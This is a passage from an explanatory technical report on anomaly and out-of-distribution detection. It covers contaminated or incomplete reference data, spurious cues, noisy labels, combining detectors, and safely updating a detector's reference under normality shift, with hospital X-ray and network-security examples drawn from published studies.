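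The hospital must know the group of every reference image and every new input, and it needs enough normal examples from each group. Dividing patients by five age bands, two sexes and three scanners gives 30 groups. A 1% threshold requires at least 99 images per group, or 2,970 in total. Using 999 per group for a more stable estimate would require nearly 30,000. If a group has no reference images, the conformal formula gives every input from it a p-value of 1, so the detector never flags any of them. The hospital therefore needs a separate rule for such groups, such as sending all their images to a radiologist.

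Equalizing false-alarm rates can also make detection rates very unequal. Suppose the anomaly scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Normal images average 0 on the ordinary scanner and 1.9 on the portable one, while fractures average 2 on both. A single threshold of 1.645 flags 60% of normal portable images and detects 64% of all fractures. Separate thresholds reduce the portable scanner's false-alarm rate to 5%, but they reduce its detection rate from 64% to 6%. Recalibration can't fix this because fractures and normal portable images get such similar scores. The hospital would need to refit the score with portable images or choose a different score.

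The choice of which groups get their own reference can also be contentious. Using a separate reference for each scanner is easy to defend, because nobody wants the scanner to affect the result. But a separate reference for each group of people could make a health problem look normal if it is common in that group. *Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience* describes the existing race-specific norms in neuropsychology as faulty and reports calls to remove race from normative models.

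Balanced data don't always produce equal performance across groups. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites a network for detecting Alzheimer's disease that performed markedly better for women, although its developers had trained it on equal numbers of women and men. Some differences between groups come from physiology, so a hospital has to measure each group's error rates even after balancing the reference.

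### Reweighting the reference

Weighted conformal methods help when the reference includes every kind of normal case but in the wrong proportions. As Bashari and colleagues note, Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the approach for covariate shift, and Podkopaev and Ramdas extended it to changes in how common each class is. Each reference example gets a weight w, equal to how common such an input is among current normal inputs divided by how common it is in the reference. The p-value becomes

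p(x) = [w(x) + Σ<sub>i: U(X<sub>i</sub>) ≥ U(x)</sub> w(X<sub>i</sub>)] / [w(x) + Σ<sub>i</sub> w(X<sub>i</sub>)].

Suppose 5% of 1,000 reference images come from the portable scanner, but it now produces 30% of normal images. Each image from that scanner gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each other image gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Suppose also that 20 reference images, 10 of them from the portable scanner, score at least as high as a new image from that scanner. The new image's ordinary p-value is 21/1,001, or 2.1%, and its weighted p-value is 7.3%, so a test at the 5% level flags it without the weights but not with them.

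If the weights are correct, this weighting controls the false-alarm rate for the current mixture of images, but not for each scanner separately. It also makes the result depend heavily on 50 images. By a standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², the weighted reference is only as informative as about 430 equally weighted images.

The hospital can estimate the weights without group labels by training a model to distinguish reference images from recent ones and using its predictions. But almost all the recent images have to be normal. If they include an outbreak of a new disease, the model will treat the diseased images as an underrepresented normal group and give large weights to similar reference images, which raises the diseased images' p-values. Weighting also can't restore a group that is completely missing from the reference, because there are no examples to weight.

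### When the training data contain a misleading cue

A reference can be free of anomalies and include every group, yet still lead a classifier to rely on the wrong features. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied cues that correlate with a class without being part of it. In their main test, they trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, varying how often each kind appeared against its usual background. They then tested the network on pictures of water or land with no bird.

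The detector's FPR95 on the empty scenes was 59.9% when the background gave no information about the bird and 74.4% when 90% of the birds had matching backgrounds. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird". FPR95 varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Most of the difficulty remained without the correlation, perhaps because every training picture showed water or land.

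In a second test, a network learned to recognise grey hair in photographs of celebrities, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in its training data were men. The OOD inputs were bald men, whom the network classified as grey-haired 86.5% of the time. The table gives the FPR95 of five scores on these photographs and on unrelated images.

| Score | Bald men | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.7% | 22.6% |
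| ODIN | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Energy | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Gram | 81.2% | 3.1% |

Several of the five detectors worked well on unrelated images, but all of them failed on bald men. The same could happen in a hospital if most of the pneumothorax images in training show a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. A fracture patient with a drain might then look like a typical pneumothorax patient by every score.

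Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated both tests with 12 scores, using features from a pretrained ResNet-50. On the bald men, every score had an FPR95 between 93.7% and 99.6%. On the empty scenes, FPR95 ranged from 4.7% to 91.7%, with nearest-neighbour distance at 4.8% and maximum softmax probability at 87.9%. A shared cue therefore doesn't always make every score fail. The features may still contain the information a detector needs, and some scores use it better than others.

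Their own method, SPROD, changes what the detector stores:

1. Average the features of each class and assign every training image to the nearest average.
2. Within each class, split the correctly assigned images from the wrongly assigned ones, which often have an unusual background, and average each group separately.
3. Reassign every image to the nearest of its own class's averages, then recalculate them.
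4. Use the distance from a new input to the nearest of all these averages as its anomaly score.

A waterbird photographed on land then has its own group, and the average for waterbirds on water is less distorted. On images of urban and country cars with misleading backgrounds and objects, the method had an FPR95 of 19.0%, compared with 39.0% for the best older score. On empty scenes and bald men, its results were almost the same as those of nearest-neighbour distance.

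### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels are a different kind of error, because the images are normal. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 image classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

Much of the problem came from normal images that the classifier got wrong. Maximum softmax probability distinguished these from OOD images no better than chance, with a median AUROC of about 0.5. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6. Wrong training labels make the classifier misclassify more normal images, so more of them look unfamiliar.

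Scores based on feature distances performed best when labels were wrong. On clothing photographs from shopping websites, with 38% of the labels wrong, the best result for maximum softmax probability fell from 0.776 to 0.660, while the best for nearest-neighbour distance stayed at about 0.85. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't use labels, so wrong labels can affect it only through the features the network learned.

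Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also fitted the detectors that need labels in two ways, on a small set with correct labels and on the larger training set with some wrong ones. The Mahalanobis distance did better with the larger set, while the Gram score did slightly better with the clean one. This fits Bashari and colleagues' finding that size can matter more than cleanliness, although the two studies concern different kinds of error.

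Training methods designed for noisy labels don't necessarily restore out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these methods in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, six produced classifiers with accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their near-OOD AUROCs ranged from 0.478 to 0.774. On a set of food photographs with real labelling errors, though, the most accurate classifier was also the best detector. All the figures come from single training runs.

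Switching between softmax, energy and three other output scores hardly changed which classifiers did best. The weakness was in the classifiers, so computing a different score from the same outputs couldn't remove it. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) instead corrects for wrong labels during training, and reports better detection than existing methods in its experiments.

### Why more detectors don't repair a shared reference

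A combined detector usually trains its classifiers on the same images and ranks its scores against the same reference, so errors in these data can affect every part of the system.

Anomalies in the reference limit how many new anomalies any score can detect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference images are fractures and the threshold is 1%, so the detector flags an image only if at most nine reference images score at least as high. If new fractures resemble the stored ones, a new fracture is equally likely to take any rank among the 51, so it is among the ten highest only 10/51, or about 20%, of the time. Even a score that separates fractures from normal images perfectly can therefore detect no more than about 20% of new fractures. The same limit applies to a combination of ten detectors if the hospital ranks their combined score against the same reference.

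Fisher's method with its standard threshold can avoid this limit. Three p-values of 2.6%, about the average a perfect score would give a new fracture, combine to 0.13%. But related scores need a corrected threshold, and estimating their dependence from the contaminated reference brings the problem back. The stored fractures get high values on all the scores, which makes the scores look more closely related than they are.

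When the reference leaves out some normal cases, combining detectors can concentrate false alarms on those cases. Suppose the reference omits portable X-rays, which are taken at the bedside and make up 10% of normal images. Five scores each flag 60% of normal portable images and 5% of other normal images, and their errors are independent within each group. A majority vote flags 68% of the portable images but only 0.1% of the others. The total false-alarm rate falls from 10.5% to 6.9%, but portable images account for more than 98% of the remaining false alarms. If the five scores always agreed, the vote would still flag 60% of the portable images.

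Agreement among the scores can also mislead the person who reviews the flag. A radiologist who sees that all five scores flagged an image may count this as five pieces of evidence for an anomaly. But if the reference contains no portable images, all five flags may result from that same gap. Five acceptances aren't reassuring either if the reference contains unnoticed fractures, because all five scores may then treat a fracture as normal.

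The results on bald men support this argument, because scores with very different formulas failed together in both studies. The results on empty scenes count against its strongest form, because nearest-neighbour distance succeeded where softmax failed. Adding a different score can help if the shared data still contain the necessary information. But a hospital can't tell whether they contain it without testing the score on examples of the missing case, and once it has those examples it can add them to the reference.

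### Building detectors on different data

If detectors fail together because they share data, the natural alternative is to give each one data from a different source. Random subsets of one collection aren't enough because they all have the same gaps, and they made detection worse in Xu and colleagues' tests.

Suppose three hospitals each build a reference, and a detector ranks every image against all three. One reference has no portable images, so the detector flags 60% of normal images when using it, compared with 5% for each of the other two. Another reference contains anomalies, so the detector catches only 20% of fractures with it, compared with 80% for each of the other two. If the errors are independent, the rule for combining the three results has the following effects.

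| Rule | Normal portable images flagged | Other normal images flagged | Fractures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reference flags | 63.9% | 14.3% | 96.8% |
| At least two flag | 6.0% | 0.7% | 70.4% |
| All three flag | 0.2% | 0.01% | 12.8% |

Flagging an image when it scores as anomalous against any of the three hospitals' references keeps one contaminated reference from hiding an anomaly, but a reference that leaves out normal cases can still cause false alarms. Requiring an anomalous score against all three prevents those false alarms but lets one contaminated reference hide an anomaly. A majority vote tolerates one faulty reference of either kind, which isn't possible with only two references. This is the best argument for separate calibration, but it depends on the hospitals having different gaps. If none of them stored images of children, healthy children would be flagged against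 all three references. The hospitals' equipment may also differ so much that all of one hospital's images look anomalous against another's reference.

Broader training data can help too. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on the bird photographs generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. The network had learned its original features from more varied data, so they probably depended less on the link between birds and backgrounds. The same pretrained network still failed on bald men, so broader training data doesn't always fix the problem.

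*SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks photographs sent to an app that recognises four architectural styles. The system works in stages, from broad ones that remove unrelated pictures to narrower ones that identify unknown styles, and each stage has its own detection method and training procedure. It produced far fewer false detections of monuments than the original app while still accepting suitable photographs, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separate training data. An image also has to pass every stage, so a normal case missing from any one stage's data can still cause a false alarm.

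Whichever design it chooses, a hospital can check for missing groups with a small test. It lists the normal conditions it knows about, such as scanners, age groups and implants, and runs about 20 confirmed normal images of each through the detector. Four or more flags among 20 images would occur only 1.6% of the time if the true false-alarm rate were 5%, but almost always if it were 60%. Smaller differences take more images to find, and the test will still miss any group that nobody listed. Staff can find such groups by looking for features that false alarms have in common, provided that someone records which flags were wrong.

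## When should the reference be changed because normal conditions have changed?

A reference that was clean and complete when a hospital collected it can still go out of date, because new scanners, software and patients change what normal X-rays look like. This kind of change in legitimate data over time is called a normality shift. If the hospital keeps the old reference, false alarms increase. If it keeps replacing the reference with recent images, any fault that lasts long enough becomes part of the reference, and the detector stops flagging it.

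Suppose the anomaly scores of normal images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. The mean then rises by 0.1 a month for a year. The same scores could result from a legitimate change, such as an older group of patients, or from a scanner sensor that is wearing out.

The hospital can keep the original reference, replace it every month with the previous month's images, or replace it only after staff confirm that the change is legitimate. The table shows the share of images flagged.

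| Reference | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.1% | 14.8% | 32.8% |
| Sliding (previous month) | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Checked, older patients | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Checked, failing sensor | 6.1% | 14.8% | 32.8% |

The fixed reference causes false alarms for a third of normal images when patients are older, but the same flags are useful warnings when a sensor is failing. The sliding reference hides those warnings and also makes the detector less sensitive to individual anomalies. Its threshold passes 2.5 in month 10, so the detector then accepts an image with a score of 2.5 that it would have flagged in January. The checked reference gives the right result in both cases, as long as staff can find the cause.

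### How OWAD updates a detector

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed OWAD, the most complete of these update methods, for security detectors that learn only from normal data. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, they point out that new kinds of attack affect such detectors less than they affect ordinary classifiers, but changes in normal behaviour affect them more. OWAD compares a set of old, confirmed normal samples with a set of new, unlabelled ones in four steps.

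The first step is calibration, which replaces each detector output with its rank among normal outputs. In an example from Han and colleagues, outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Detection doesn't change because the order stays the same, but the normal outputs are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a change in later outputs easier to see.

In the second step, OWAD tests for a shift. It sorts the calibrated outputs into five bins and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new histograms. If the old samples fill each bin equally and the new ones fill them 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.115. OWAD then mixes the two sets, splits them at random 1,000 times and counts how often the divergence is at least as large as the original. If this never happens, the p-value is 1/1,001. OWAD treats a p-value below 0.05 as a shift.

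The third step chooses which samples people should label. OWAD gives every old and new sample a weight between 0 and 1, and searches for the weights that minimise

KL(new histogram ‖ histogram of selected samples) + λ₁ · labelling cost + λ₂ · indecision.

The first term requires the selected samples to reproduce the new distribution. The second favours old samples, which already have labels, over new ones. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. OWAD also selects every new sample whose output lies outside the old range. People then check the selected new samples and remove any anomalies.

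The last step updates the detector by minimising

L + λ₃ Σ<sub>i</sub> Ω<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub>′ − θ<sub>i</sub>)²,

where L is the usual training loss and θ<sub>i</sub> and θ<sub>i</sub>′ are a network weight before and after the update. Ω<sub>i</sub> is large if that weight strongly affects the outputs for old samples that still represent normal behaviour. The detector can therefore forget outdated behaviour without losing the rest. The selected samples, without the anomalies, become the reference for the next round.

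### Results in three security applications

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic from Kyoto University, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared it with four other ways of updating the same detectors. Plain retraining used old data plus the new samples with the least certain predictions. UNLEARN used the detector's mistakes to update it while protecting important weights. The other two methods retrained the detector on selected samples, one using CADE's distance score to choose them and the other using Transcendent, a method based on p-values.

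The table shows results with a limited labelling budget at the first and third checks after initial training. The measure is AUROC for traffic and logins, and F1 for logs.

| Method | Traffic | Logs | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.85, 0.72 | 0.82, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| UNLEARN | 0.82, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.58 | 0.75, 0.79 |
| CADE | 0.82, 0.73 | – | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Transcendent | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.77 |
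| OWAD | 0.88, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.79, 0.81 |

OWAD did best throughout, but its lead was large only on the logs. Another comparison in the paper gives lower F1 scores for the first log check, 0.82 for OWAD and 0.74 for retraining, but a similar gap. CADE and Transcendent were at a disadvantage because they were designed for classifiers with labelled classes, and Han and colleagues had to modify them.

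OWAD's gain on logs came mostly from fewer false alarms. At the first check, the detector produced 2,404 false alarms and missed 135 anomalies without an update, compared with 1,491 and 120 with OWAD. Han and colleagues state that only OWAD reduced both kinds of error. That holds at the first check but not at the third, where plain retraining also reduced both. At the third check, the detector produced 6,585 false alarms and missed 39 anomalies without an update, compared with 6,213 and 28 with retraining and 2,519 and 35 with OWAD.

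To work well, OWAD needed labels for about 10% of the new traffic samples, 30% of the logs and 5% of the logins. For traffic, that meant labelling 5,000 connections once a year. Many logs were identical, so people had to label fewer than 1,000 at the first check. Some of the other methods made the detector worse than leaving it unchanged when few samples were labelled, and some beat OWAD when nearly every sample was labelled.

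### A test on a power grid

The public datasets don't record why normal behaviour changed, so Han and colleagues also tested OWAD for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese power company. The table shows false alarms for three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | – |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

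OWAD detected shifts on devices B and C, and the samples it selected helped staff trace the causes. On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed greatly. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. Labelling and explaining about 200 logs for one device took an operator about half an hour.

The test measured only false alarms, because nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained. It therefore can't show whether the updated detectors became more likely to miss attacks. Relying on the shift test alone is also risky, because it found no shift for device A even though that device's false alarms rose more than fivefold. A histogram with five bins can easily miss a change among the few most extreme scores, which are the ones that cause alarms.

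### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs instead of updating

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and withhold its answer on inputs that no longer fit. Transcend, published in 2017, does this for malware classifiers. It compares each app with earlier examples of the predicted class to calculate a p-value. If the p-value falls below that class's threshold, the system quarantines the app for an analyst.

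The original method, Transcend, has to retrain the classifier once for every training example. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their successor, Transcendent, has faster versions. One ranks new apps against a separate calibration set and took 11.5 hours. Another took 35.6 hours. It divides the data into ten parts, calculates p-values with each part in turn and decides by majority vote.

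Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48. On the apps that Transcendent accepted, F1 averaged 0.76 with the calibration-set version and 0.95 with the voting version. Rejecting apps by the classifier's own probabilities brought little or no improvement. F1 was zero on the apps that the calibration-set version rejected, so the classifier would have caught none of the malware among them.

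Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 that an average company could label, according to an earlier estimate. But the share rejected rose each year because rejection doesn't update the classifier, though it gives analysts time to label examples for retraining. A hospital could use rejection the same way, by sending images from a new scanner to radiologists until it has enough confirmed normal ones to update the reference.

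With better labels, retraining can require fewer labelled samples. He et al. had analysts correct the labels for malware's behaviours as well as its family. They report that F1 was 168% higher than with ordinary retraining when analysts examined only 10 samples, and 6% higher when they examined 100.

### Updating without human checks

Recent systems try to avoid manual labelling. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) keeps OWAD's shift test and most of its sample selection but has the model label the samples itself. The model compares each new sample with the average normal one and chooses the label, "normal" or "attack", that better explains the similarity. The paper reports an F1 up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. However, about 98% of the normal samples in its 2019 data were synthetic. The model assigning the labels was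 also trained on old data, so it is most likely to be wrong about new behaviour.

*HAD-CDA* (Akuri and Chejarla, 2026) describes a detector that continually resets its threshold to a fixed percentile of recent scores. This keeps the number of flags manageable but also nearly fixes it in advance. If the threshold is the 95th percentile and an attack makes up half of recent traffic, the detector can flag only about a tenth of the attack.

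Other designs allow for more than one kind of normal. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) notes that the same score can be normal under some conditions and anomalous under others, and its method adjusts the decision boundary during use. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a method that stores several normal patterns and switches them on and off, partly so that recurring anomalies don't come to be treated as normal. Switching suits conditions that come and go. At Los Alamos, one user could log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A reference that kept only the third week would have been far too permissive in the fifth.

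### Why flags can't settle the question

A new customer group, a broken sensor or an attack can each increase the number of flags. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained only on normal data can't distinguish a normality shift from real anomalies without labels. Drago and colleagues list legitimate causes of changed network traffic, including new services and new company policies, alongside attackers who change their techniques. A more sensitive shift test would detect the change sooner but wouldn't identify its cause, so someone has to look for the cause outside the detector.

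| Possible cause | Outside evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New customers or software | Enrolment figures, update records, confirmed normal examples | Add checked examples to the reference |
| Broken sensor | A second sensor, a test on a known object, maintenance records | Repair the sensor and keep the reference |
| Attack | Access records, an investigation of affected machines | Contain the attack and keep its data out of the reference |

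A plausible explanation for unusual data isn't enough to justify changing the reference, because the data may also have a second cause. An attack may begin on the day of a software update, so the update may not explain all of that day's unusual traffic. An adversary can also change its behaviour gradually, so that automatic updates to the reference cause the behaviour to be classed as normal.

A change can also produce no flags. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that the meaning of the data can change while their distribution stays the same. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose measured features match those of harmless apps. Only confirmed labels can reveal such a change, so a hospital should have radiologists check some accepted images even when the detector flags nothing.

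### Conditions for a safe update

Han and colleagues recommend checking for shifts regularly and after events such as system updates. Updating early seems to help. On the supercomputer logs, a detector updated at the first check had an F1 of about 0.65 at the third, while one updated at the second check stayed below 0.45. Even with frequent checks, the hospital should change the reference only when outside evidence shows that the shift is legitimate, and then take four precautions.

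The hospital should save each reference with its model, thresholds and the reason for the change, so that it can undo a bad update. Comparing new scores with old versions also reveals slow drift. In the twelve-month example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between one month's scores and the next is 0.04, well below the limit of 0.14 for random variation with 200 images in each sample. The distance between the original scores and those of month 12 is 0.45.

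The hospital should keep a clean core of confirmed normal images and known anomalies that automatic updates can't alter. After an update, the detector should still accept the normal images and flag the anomalies. Staff may have to retire some normal examples, such as images from a scanner no longer in use, but they should do so deliberately. Some methods preserve earlier knowledge without storing old data. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), for example, freezes parts of the model and combines old and new weights. That saves storage, but without any old examples the hospital couldn't test what the detector had forgotten.

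Radiologists should examine the highest-scoring images in the new batch first and remove only real anomalies, as in Bashari and colleagues' method for cleaning a reference. They should also check a random sample, because some anomalies have ordinary scores. If 60 random images contain no anomalies, the hospital can be 95% confident that anomalies make up less than 5% of the batch.

**The thresholds and every combined score need to be re-tested.** A new scanner may change feature distance much more than softmax confidence. If the hospital updates only one score's reference, the other can keep producing false alarms, and a rule that flags an image when any score is unusual will repeat all of them. The scores may also become more closely related, which makes the old corrections to Fisher's and Stouffer's methods wrong. The hospital must therefore recalculate each score's p-values and the final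 threshold on separate images confirmed to be normal. It can then run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and have a radiologist review the images where they disagree, especially those that only the old version flags.
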